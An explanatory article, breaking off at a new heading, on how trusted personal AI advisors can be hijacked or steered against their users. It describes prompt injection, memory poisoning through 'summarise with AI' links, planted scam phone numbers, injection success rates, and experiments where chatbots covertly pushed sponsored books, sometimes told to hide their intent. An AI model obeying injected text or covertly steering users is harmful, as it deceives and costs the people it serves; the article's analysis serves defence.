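# When a Trusted Personal AI Advisor Works Against Its User

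## What it means to trust a personal AI advisor fully

A personal AI advisor is an AI assistant that one person consults regularly and that knows a good deal about them. It may also sort information or act for them. In practice it is usually a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which the same person also uses for work and recipes. MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a summary of a 2024 report of the same name by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, defines an advanced AI assistant as a software agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and plans and carries out actions for the user, in line with what the user expects. An assistant may not meet those expectations. An advisor is compromised when its advice serves someone or something other than the user, whatever the cause.

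Suppose a user keeps £40,000 in an ordinary savings account and asks her advisor whether she should move it. The advisor can do four things for her. It can answer her question by comparing rates and recommending a product. It can remember that she dislikes risk and wants to retire in six years, because the software around the model stores notes or a summary of earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads when a new one begins. It can filter what she reads if she lets it summarise her email, news and search results, which means it decides how much she hears about falling rates or savings scams. It can also make the transfer if she has connected it to her bank.

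People become less willing to use an AI as it gains more control over their money, though the drop is perhaps smaller than one would guess. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people in April 2026, and its *AI Consumer Research* tested almost exactly this case. Of those shown the idea for saving and investing, 34% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that only made suggestions, 28% one that moved money after asking permission each time, and 20% one that moved money by itself within goals set in advance.

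### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots (49% in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024) and 24% use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only one adult in five had used a chatbot for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. Health use seems to be growing fast. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reported a May 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 29% of adults used AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. In October 2026 only 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, and 40% of those, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

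British figures look similar. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults by Florence Enock and Helen Margetts, in which 31% of regular users had gone to a chatbot for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. The FCA found that 16% of consumers currently use AI for at least one personal finance task, and 61% of that group ask it what they should do. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* gives a much larger figure. The two probably measure different things, since the FCA asked about current use for a list of named tasks, and the lower figure is safer to use. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found in September 2025 that among people who use AI search tools, 17% often or always use them instead of consulting a finance professional.

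Conversation logs don't depend on what people remember. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 6% of them as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found similar concerns among users who treat ChatGPT as an advisor, with health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%) the most frequent topics.

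### The advisor as bodyguard

Some researchers also want the advisor to protect its user from manipulation by others. A fraudster or a persuasive sales bot knows more than its target and never gets tired, but an assistant can read the same message with more knowledge than the user and as much patience as the sender. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes AI agents as a possible "epistemic backstop" against certain kinds of manipulation and deception, and as a way to even out high-stakes dealings where one side holds most of the information.

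*LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a second model that follows a user's conversation with another AI and gives the user private advice about it. The warden does not block or rewrite anything, so the user is free to ignore it. It reduced the effect of manipulation in simulations and with real users, which is encouraging. The reason is less clear, because the user study cannot separate the effect of the warden's advice from the effects of its alerts or its mere presence. If alerts or presence matter much, people would be responding to having a warden, and a bad warden would benefit from that as much as a good one.

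The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, calls it a "dangerous assumption" that people can trust systems nobody has made trustworthy. He also points out that a good assistant will need access to everything its user does, a greater intimacy than anyone has with an email provider or a phone. The bodyguard proposal requires the same intimacy, because a guard can't detect that a message is aimed at a user's particular weakness without information about that weakness.

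### Able, and on your side

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant, or its developer, has the right motives. The user with £40,000 needs both. An advisor that is bad at arithmetic may cost her money by accident, but she has some chance of noticing, because accidental errors don't consistently favour one outcome and some are obviously wrong. A competent advisor that favours a particular fund will get the arithmetic right, so its bias is harder to notice.

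People seem to distinguish between trusting an AI's competence and trusting its alignment. In the FCA's survey, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly and 53% to give useful guidance, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information and 15% to handle personal data responsibly. The 16% figure is ambiguous because a tool can mislead by mistake. The 15% figure, the lowest of the four, is closer to a measure of alignment trust alone. Trust in developers is also low. In a May 2026 CNN poll, 69% of Americans had little or no trust that AI companies would act in their users' best interest.

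Most people say they do not fully trust these systems, yet use of them keeps rising. Both can be true because what people say about trust is separate from reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the advice. Reliance can be lower or higher than stated trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants liked the AI's advice better than a human's, but neither changed what they did when incentives were attached to their choices. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK had 20 minutes with GPT-4o and were told that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, careers or relationships reported having followed its advice. That figure needs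 to be discounted, because 59.5% of the control group, who had talked with a chatbot about hobbies, reported the same.

### Measuring reliance

Psychologists have a better instrument than asking. In a judge-advisor experiment one person, the judge, makes a first estimate alone, then sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final answer. The judge alone decides. The measure is called weight of advice:

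weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the user first thinks she should move £10,000 of her savings. The advisor recommends moving all £40,000, and she settles on £22,000. Her figure rose by £12,000 out of a possible £30,000, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had moved the whole sum. The ratio is unreliable when the advice and the first estimate are nearly the same, because a trivial change can then produce a huge or negative number, so researchers usually trim such cases.

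People typically move towards a human advisor's advice but give too much weight to their own first judgement. So far, they seem to treat AI advice in much the same way. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert, after trimming. When participants saw recommendations from two AIs at once, the weight on the personal AI fell to 0.28, with 0.37 on the other AI and 0.35 on the participant's own starting point, according to a fitted model of their final forecasts.

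The closest experiment to the savings example is a South Korean study by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026). *Do People Follow AI Advice?* asked 400 employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their choice. Of the 81% who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, going about half the way. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Including a short written rationale made no detectable difference.

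Participants saw the advice once, without knowing which model had produced it, and it still shifted how much risk they took on. The result can be read as reassuring because nobody simply handed over the decision, but whoever controls the recommendation does not need full trust to profit from it. If the 37% applied to the savings account, which is a very loose extrapolation, people would move £14,800 more on average when a compromised advisor recommended moving all £40,000 than when an honest one recommended moving nothing.

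Full trust means giving the advice a weight near 1, the far end of this scale, without an independent check, which is a test of the advice that the advisor cannot influence. A user who moves the whole £40,000 after ringing her bank and reading the fund's documents also has a weight of 1, but she is not reckless, because she has checked the advice. A high weight is not a mistake in itself. If the advisor is loyal and knows everything she knows and more, averaging its answer with her own guess only makes the result worse, which is why full trust tempts sensible people. The measure also requires a first estimate, so it doesn't work for someone who asks the advisor before forming any view.

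Few people fully trust an AI advisor today, at least with money. Among people who used AI when shopping for a savings account, 75% told the FCA's researchers that they had compared its advice with other information, and 22% said they had followed its suggestion. These groups are small, and respondents could choose both answers. Some people are closer to full trust. About 21% of UK consumers use AI at least monthly and trust it to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. Of these, 51% would probably let an AI act autonomously on their finances, compared with 21% of regular users without that trust.

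### Manipulation, and the ways an advisor turns

Manipulation here means hidden influence that bypasses a person's own judgement, whereas persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules. The words on the screen are identical in both cases, so reading the advice more carefully would not reveal the difference.

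An advisor can come to work against its user in three ways. An outsider can hijack it, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. Its provider can steer it towards recommending a partner's savings product or prolonging conversations. Or its training can unintentionally leave it with aims or habits that conflict with the user's interests. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists all three. The FCA's survey found public concern about the first two, with 63% highly concerned that AI in financial services could get them hacked and 63% that it would recommend products that benefit companies rather than them. The third was not among the survey's twelve listed concerns.

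Bad advice from a stranger is an old problem, and people have defences against it. A man who phones a user to sell her a bond does not know that she has £40,000 or that she is anxious about retirement. He gets one call, and afterwards she can ask someone else about it.

A compromised advisor already has details such as how much money is involved and what worries the user, because she shared them. Personal details make advice more persuasive, though only modestly in a one-session trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where reported advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had them. The advisor can also influence many decisions over time. It can recommend a fund in March and reassure her about its losses in June, and no single answer has to be outrageous.

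The last difference is the hardest to defend against: when the user wants a second opinion, she may ask the advisor itself. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans who used chatbots for election information in 2026 used them to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. If the user does the same with money, she will paste her bank's fraud warning into the chat and ask whether to take it seriously. If the advisor also sorts her inbox, the warning may never reach her.

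## How outsiders hijack an assistant

Hijacking means that an outsider changes an advisor's behaviour without the consent of its user or its provider. An outsider can do this just by getting the assistant to read some text, without breaking into anyone's account. An assistant that summarises web pages and sorts email reads a great deal of text by strangers.

### Why a model can take text for an instruction

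Prompt injection is text in a page, message or link that an AI system treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. It can happen because the boundary between instructions and data is less firm in a language model than in an ordinary program. If someone types "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell, the spreadsheet only displays the words. Before a language model answers, the software around it combines the provider's rules, saved notes about the user, the conversation so far and any page or email the assistant has fetched into one long text, and the model produces its answer from all of it. Labels show where each part begins, and developers train their models to follow the user rather than a web page, but this training sometimes fails, and the model then treats a sentence in a web page as a command.

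In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) learned a correction to the numbers a model computes while it reads, for each of six openly available models. Adding the correction made the model rely more on claims it could not check, and subtracting it made the model rely on them less. In one example, a model had to total a customer's March spending from a list of bank transactions, and someone had planted a message in the list that asked for a money transfer first. The model ignored the message and reported the total when the correction was subtracted, but sent the money when it was added.

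A scammer can't adjust a commercial assistant this way. But the message was identical both times, so the outcome depended on how readily the model accepted text whose author it could not verify. An assistant has to accept some unverified text, or it could not use search results or rely on what its user says about when she wants to retire.

### From one click to advice weeks later

Suppose the woman with £40,000 in savings is reading about interest rates on a financial blog and clicks a button that offers to summarise the article with AI. The button links to her own assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt that the blog's owner wrote. Most major assistants accept such links and open with the prompt already in the input box. In the cases Microsoft described in February 2026, the assistant ran the prompt immediately.

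The prompt asks for a summary, which she gets, and also asks the assistant to remember this blog as a source to rely on for financial questions. Because the request arrives in the box where she types, a model trained to distrust web pages has little reason to distrust it. If the assistant complies, it saves a note about the blog next to the true ones about her dislike of risk and her retirement in six years. This is memory poisoning, which means planting false facts or instructions in the notes an assistant keeps between conversations.

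Three weeks later she asks whether to move her savings. The model reads the new note along with the old ones, relies on the blog and recommends a fund the blog promotes. She has no reason to connect the recommendation with a button she has forgotten. Microsoft describes a similar hypothetical case in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier.

A user may not notice an attack when it happens. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested whether successful injections against tool-using agents left any trace in the final answer. It calls a success without a trace "covert", and found that covert success depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the planted instruction. An attack designed to make the agent return to the task had the highest rate of covert success across four models. The summary button has the same structure, because the user gets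 the summary she asked for. The tests covered only single exchanges, and a user might spot the problem later in a longer conversation.

The hard part for an attacker is probably getting a malicious rule into the assistant's memory. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that read and edit files on a user's machine. They ran the agents in a workspace built for a fictional software engineer, with one folder for code and another for personal finance. Text from outside rarely led the agents to overwrite their memory files. But once a malicious rule was in those files, it could influence the current session and later ones. How often it did so varied a lot with the model and the attacker's goal. One of the three goals was to make the agent favour a brand.

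The researchers did not test the memory of ordinary chatbots, so their results only roughly apply to the savings user, but they do explain why the button is a clever trick. The attacker doesn't need to persuade the assistant to trust a stranger's page, because the user gives it the instruction herself. People do something similar when they copy ready-made instruction files for their agents from public collections, which Gadgil and colleagues describe as common. They also recorded whether the planted rule was still in the files at the end, separately from whether the agent followed it. This matters because an assistant that ignores a bad note may still read it again later.

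### What Microsoft found

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipe sites. Each one told the assistant to remember something, apply it in future conversations or treat a site as a trusted source. Most of the published examples did little more than ask the assistant to list a site as a good source. The most aggressive ones inserted complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points.

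Every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a code package and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to get a company into AI memory and cited more often. Marketers presumably saw this as the next version of search optimisation. A fraud filter would miss the practice because the companies were only describing themselves favourably.

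Microsoft also pointed out that many of these sites have comment sections and forums. If an assistant has a note that a health site is authoritative, it may give the same weight to whatever a stranger posts under an article. A company that only wanted more citations could therefore make its customers' assistants easier for a criminal to exploit.

The study counted attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied by assistant and changed over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of a bankrupt business and a child playing a predatory game are hypothetical. The true number of companies could be much higher, because a button on a web page leaves no trace in email unless somebody sends the link. Microsoft sells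 both an assistant and security software, so it has reasons to publicise the threat and to say that its own product resists it. I think the 31 companies are good evidence that ordinary firms will try this, but almost no evidence of how often it works.

Users can view and delete saved notes in most assistants, but someone has to suspect a problem before she goes looking.

### Feeding the assistant false sources

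An outsider can also falsify what the assistant reads without tampering with the assistant. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described scammers who were "attacking the web itself" by planting false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university sites, in blogs, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. An assistant that repeats such a number has followed its user's instructions. It searched, found several sources that agreed, and reported the number they gave. Clearing its memory doesn't help, and neither does teaching it to ignore commands in web pages, because these pages contain none.

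The largest reported campaign of this type involves customer-service numbers. Researchers at Vigilance Security, an Israeli company, call it Dark Sourcery and have detected attacks targeting 374 well-known brands, including Lufthansa, Chase and Airbnb. According to Globes, thousands of new malicious posts appear every day, and people who call the numbers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official rates. The researchers reported the problem to Google, which classed it as outside the scope of its rewards programme for security flaws, and to OpenAI, which closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that 374 is the company's own count and that nobody has established the campaign's full extent.

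In July 2026, Marcia Hannon needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The number on the tickets no longer worked and the online chat queue did not move, so she rang a number she found through Google. The man who answered emailed her an authorisation form with the airline's logo, and a $4,500 charge from an unrelated company followed, according to The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026). American Express flagged the charge as suspicious. Her case is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the planted numbers appeared in ordinary search results as well as in Google's AI summaries. However, The Points Guy also found Google's AI Mode recommending a false "escalation line" for Swiss. That number came from the hacked website of a fertility clinic, according to Travel Noire's *Scammers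 Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers*.

AI models often give wrong phone numbers even when no scammer is involved. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* checked seven models' answers to 178 prompts about brands against the brands' own customer-service pages, and 64% matched. Outdated numbers counted as failures, so the remaining 36% is not a fraud rate.

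The best-known figures on risky shopping sites come from Podqi, a company that sells brand protection. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about 151 brands, collecting 6,795 answers. A site that Podqi classed as risky appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site presented it as a place to buy, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% gave a warning. Asking for a brand's regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that this happened even for about 40 brands that have no local shop, because fake ones existed online.

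Of the 718 domains that Podqi classed as "risky", 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead addresses that somebody could buy and misuse later, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Podqi also wrote the questions and chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters like to copy.

Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down fraudulent sites, asked four assistants how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that in June 2026 about 49 of 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a link to a live malicious site. In one of them, Microsoft's Copilot gave an imitation of the Wells Fargo login page as its first link. In Netcraft's 2025 test, 34% of the sites in the answers did not belong to the brand, but most of those were unused addresses that the model had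 made up. These results suggest that the error has become rarer but more dangerous, although the two tests differ too much for a real comparison.

The relevant figure is 1.7% for someone asking where to log in to her bank, and probably higher for someone looking for a discount on trainers. Defunct brands seem especially easy to abuse. After the British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley lost its website in a takeover, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the shop to people who asked for its bags. Futurism reported the case, which came from the scam-checking service Ask Silver.

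The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. Marketplace describes a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant over real ones.

Planted falsehoods are less successful in news than in shopping. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to chatbots and search engines. NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results called for more caution. I suspect the difference from shopping is that journalists and fact-checkers write about false claims about a war, and a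 model can find what they wrote, whereas nobody publishes a rebuttal of a fake shop that opened last week.

### How often injection works now

Success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the test. Three independent tests from late 2026 each used a different method. *INFUSE* (2026) attacked 19 models through the tools and content that agents use, and had another language model judge whether each attack had worked. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in documents that models had to use to write compliance paperwork. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested agents working in email, the code-sharing site GitHub and the office chat service Slack against an attacker that searches for better versions of its attack.

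| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| *INFUSE* | Average of all 19 models 19.6%; Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4%; GPT-4o-mini 33.8%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview 41.9% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 10.7%; GPT-4o 55.8%; three small open models 83.8% to 89.7% |
| *Divide and Inject*, email | GPT-5.6-Luna 37.0%; GPT-5.1 66.7%; GPT-4.1 70.4% |
| *Divide and Inject*, GitHub | GPT-5.6-Luna 7.4%; GPT-5.1 44.4%; GPT-4.1 40.7% |
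| *Divide and Inject*, Slack | GPT-5.6-Luna 0%; GPT-5.1 37.0%; GPT-4.1 88.9% |

Newer models do better, but no model in the table does well everywhere. No attack on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in Slack, but more than a third did in email, where a personal advisor would encounter most strangers. The rates in that test are multiples of one ninth before averaging, so each is probably based on very few cases.

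In the compliance test, Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in to attacks that tried to override its task, and it rarely leaked information (2%) or suppressed content (5%). Its average of 10.7% must therefore come mostly from other attacks, most likely falsification, which succeeded against GPT-4o every time. A planted instruction to report one figure differently may look like part of the document, while an instruction to email a stranger the user's passwords looks wrong in almost any context. A single wrong figure can be enough to make a savings recommendation wrong.

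Developers publish rates of their own in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reported success rates for indirect injection in coding work, where the attack arrives in material the agent reads. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites them, they were 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, is

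1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figure for ten is close to 38%, but the figure for a hundred is only 63%, so the attempts were not independent, and some targets seem to have resisted every attempt. That is good news, but 63% is still high when an attacker can easily keep trying. The card is a year old and concerns code, so it is a poor guide to what a current assistant does with an email.

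Developers have changed their defences in several ways. Microsoft says that it now blocks known injection patterns, marks external content as separate from the user's instructions, lets users see and control saved memories, and monitors for new forms of attack. Gadgil and colleagues report that Anthropic closed a hole in Claude Code after Cisco researchers showed that a malicious software package could rewrite the agent's memory and survive a restart. Some developers also pay outsiders to attack a model before its release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists an injection contest and a public bug bounty among these checks, both run by the testing firm Gray Swan.

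It is doubtful how much of this would survive a determined attacker. Gadgil and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and co-authors in which attackers who tailored their method to the defence got past 12 published defences, at rates above 90%. Resisting an attack can also make an assistant less useful. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant of the *INFUSE* models in the table, completed 75.0% of its tasks properly in normal conditions but only 52.6% under attack, even though the attacker mostly failed to take control.

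### Small cues

An outsider may steer an assistant through the layout of a web page, without instructions or lies. Much of that layout is meant to influence choices, for example by preselecting an option or putting it in bold, and an agent that shops or invests for its user chooses from such pages.

Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading models a decision task that psychologists had designed for people. The chooser compares options in a table and can pay to uncover information about them before picking one. The researchers then added a default option, a suggestion, highlighting of some of the information, or a nudge calculated from a model of human choice. Cues that shift human choices slightly had far larger effects on the models, sometimes improving outcomes and sometimes worsening them. Some agents paid far too much to uncover information. Others chose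 without uncovering any, as Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had noted in an early version of the work, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*.

Prompting the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, did not reliably help. Recent models that reason at length before answering came closer to human levels in some configurations, but the improvement was inconsistent and took a lot of computing. The task was abstract and nobody was trying to cheat the agent, so the size of the effect on a real investment page is unknown. The effect is still worrying because a seller can test a page against the popular assistants as often as it likes and keep the layout that works.

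Cruder tricks also work on many agents. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips, though Claude Opus never did. For the savings user, the choice of model may therefore matter more than her own care, at least once she has let the assistant make the transfer and no longer sees the page it chose from.

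## Providers that steer their own users

The company that runs an assistant can steer it without hijacking it, because the company already writes the model's rules, chooses its training data and runs its search tool. A reseller, such as a bank or shop that rents a model from its developer and offers it to customers under its own name, has much of the same power.

### How a company can tilt an answer

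Suppose the woman with £40,000 asks her question to her bank's chatbot, which runs on a model the bank rents from another company. The bank wants her to buy its own fund, which charges higher fees than a rival fund tracking the same index.

The simplest method is a standing instruction, which developers call a system prompt. A provider or reseller places this text ahead of every conversation, and users normally don't see it. Adding or deleting a line that tells the model to favour the bank's fund takes a minute. A hidden instruction doesn't prove disloyalty, because many are useful, such as one that stops a pharmacy's chatbot from suggesting doses for children.

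Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples that the company has chosen. If a bank's examples consistently favor its own funds, the model learns that preference, and there is no written instruction for a customer or journalist to find. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings or repeated the official Chinese position on them, even when people ran copies on their own computers. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had to train the model further to remove this behavior, and published the result as R1 1776.

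The bank can also steer users without changing the model, by controlling the ranking of options. An assistant usually finds products with a search tool and compares only what the tool returns. If the tool returns five funds but never the cheap rival, an unbiased model will compare the five fairly and still recommend a poor one.

In paid placement, another company pays the bank for a better position. The payment might buy first place in the ranking, a line in the standing instructions or a labelled box under the answer. Of the three, the customer can see only the box.

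### From labelled boxes to secret instructions

Advertising in ChatGPT is near the open end of this range. OpenAI began testing it on 9 February 2026 with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans, the two cheapest. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a user who asks for recipe ideas may see an ad for a grocery delivery service after the answer. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), every ad is labelled and kept separate from the answer, and advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads.

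OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. By October 2026 it was extending ads to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI keeps ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health, mental health and politics, but it evidently allows financial advertising. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites estimates by the data firm Sensor Tower that financial services' share of American ad spending in ChatGPT rose from 2% in April to 13% in September.

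Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. To address that worry, OpenAI separates the system that selects ads from the one that writes answers. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* describes the ad system as a language model called the orchestrator, which summarises the conversation, fetches possible ads, judges whether one would be useful to the user and only then considers its value to the advertiser.

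If that description is accurate, an advertiser can't pay for a sentence in the answer, but outsiders have no easy way to verify the description. In March 2026 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That is reassuring about the ads people can see, but it would not reveal a breach of the separation between ads and answers, because users who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust.

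OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer ad format in September 2026, Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking an ad. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that businesses can also publish such an agent for free, and OpenAI builds it from the instructions and product list they supply. The chat has its own label, so the arrangement is not hidden. But the user has moved, within one app, from an advisor that is supposed to be neutral to a language model whose standing instructions come from the seller.

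Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network X. In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 to reveal its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. xAI publicly blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and promised to publish its prompts.

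Publishing Grok's instructions did not prevent the next failure. In July 2025 xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate, and within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a separate code update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

Outsiders still don't know whether anyone senior at xAI wanted the February and May changes. By xAI's own account, a single employee could alter what the assistant told everyone, which is hardly better for users. Both changes came to light because the instruction leaked or the output was bizarre. An instruction to describe one savings product slightly more warmly than another would not produce such odd output, so the public probably knows only about the clumsy cases.

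### Steering people towards a book

Experiments can measure competent steering because the researchers know what they told the model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers browse a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and pick one to receive. A random fifth of the books each person saw were secretly sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

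Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed another version to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They also tested the persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and separately with an instruction to hide what it was doing.

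| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
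| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they followed it. Choosing a model carefully may protect a shopper from fake deals, but it offers little protection from the company that writes the instructions.

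Correct detection is a strict measure. The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system favoured. They scored the share each person got right and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. With the persuading chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named.

The models' tactics explain part of this. They praised sponsored books lavishly, but so often that praise did not predict who would be persuaded. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The next best were links between the sponsored book and the reader's stated tastes. These are associations, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare, so a fact-checker would find little to correct in such a conversation.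 The same would be true of a bank's chatbot that mentioned every real drawback of a rival fund but none of the drawbacks of the bank's own.

Hiding its intent made the chatbot about 20 points less persuasive, mainly because it described the other books more fairly. It still sold sponsored books at almost twice the rate of the search page, and fewer than one participant in ten could identify them. A provider that feared exposure might well accept the drop in persuasion.

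After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion versions, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest and conclude that the models had produced real conviction, which is a slightly generous reading given the size of that loss.

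The experiment covered one short session and a cheap product. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so sponsored books were on average no worse than the others. The results show that a provider can influence people's choices, but not that this left them worse off.

### Steering investors to the worse fund

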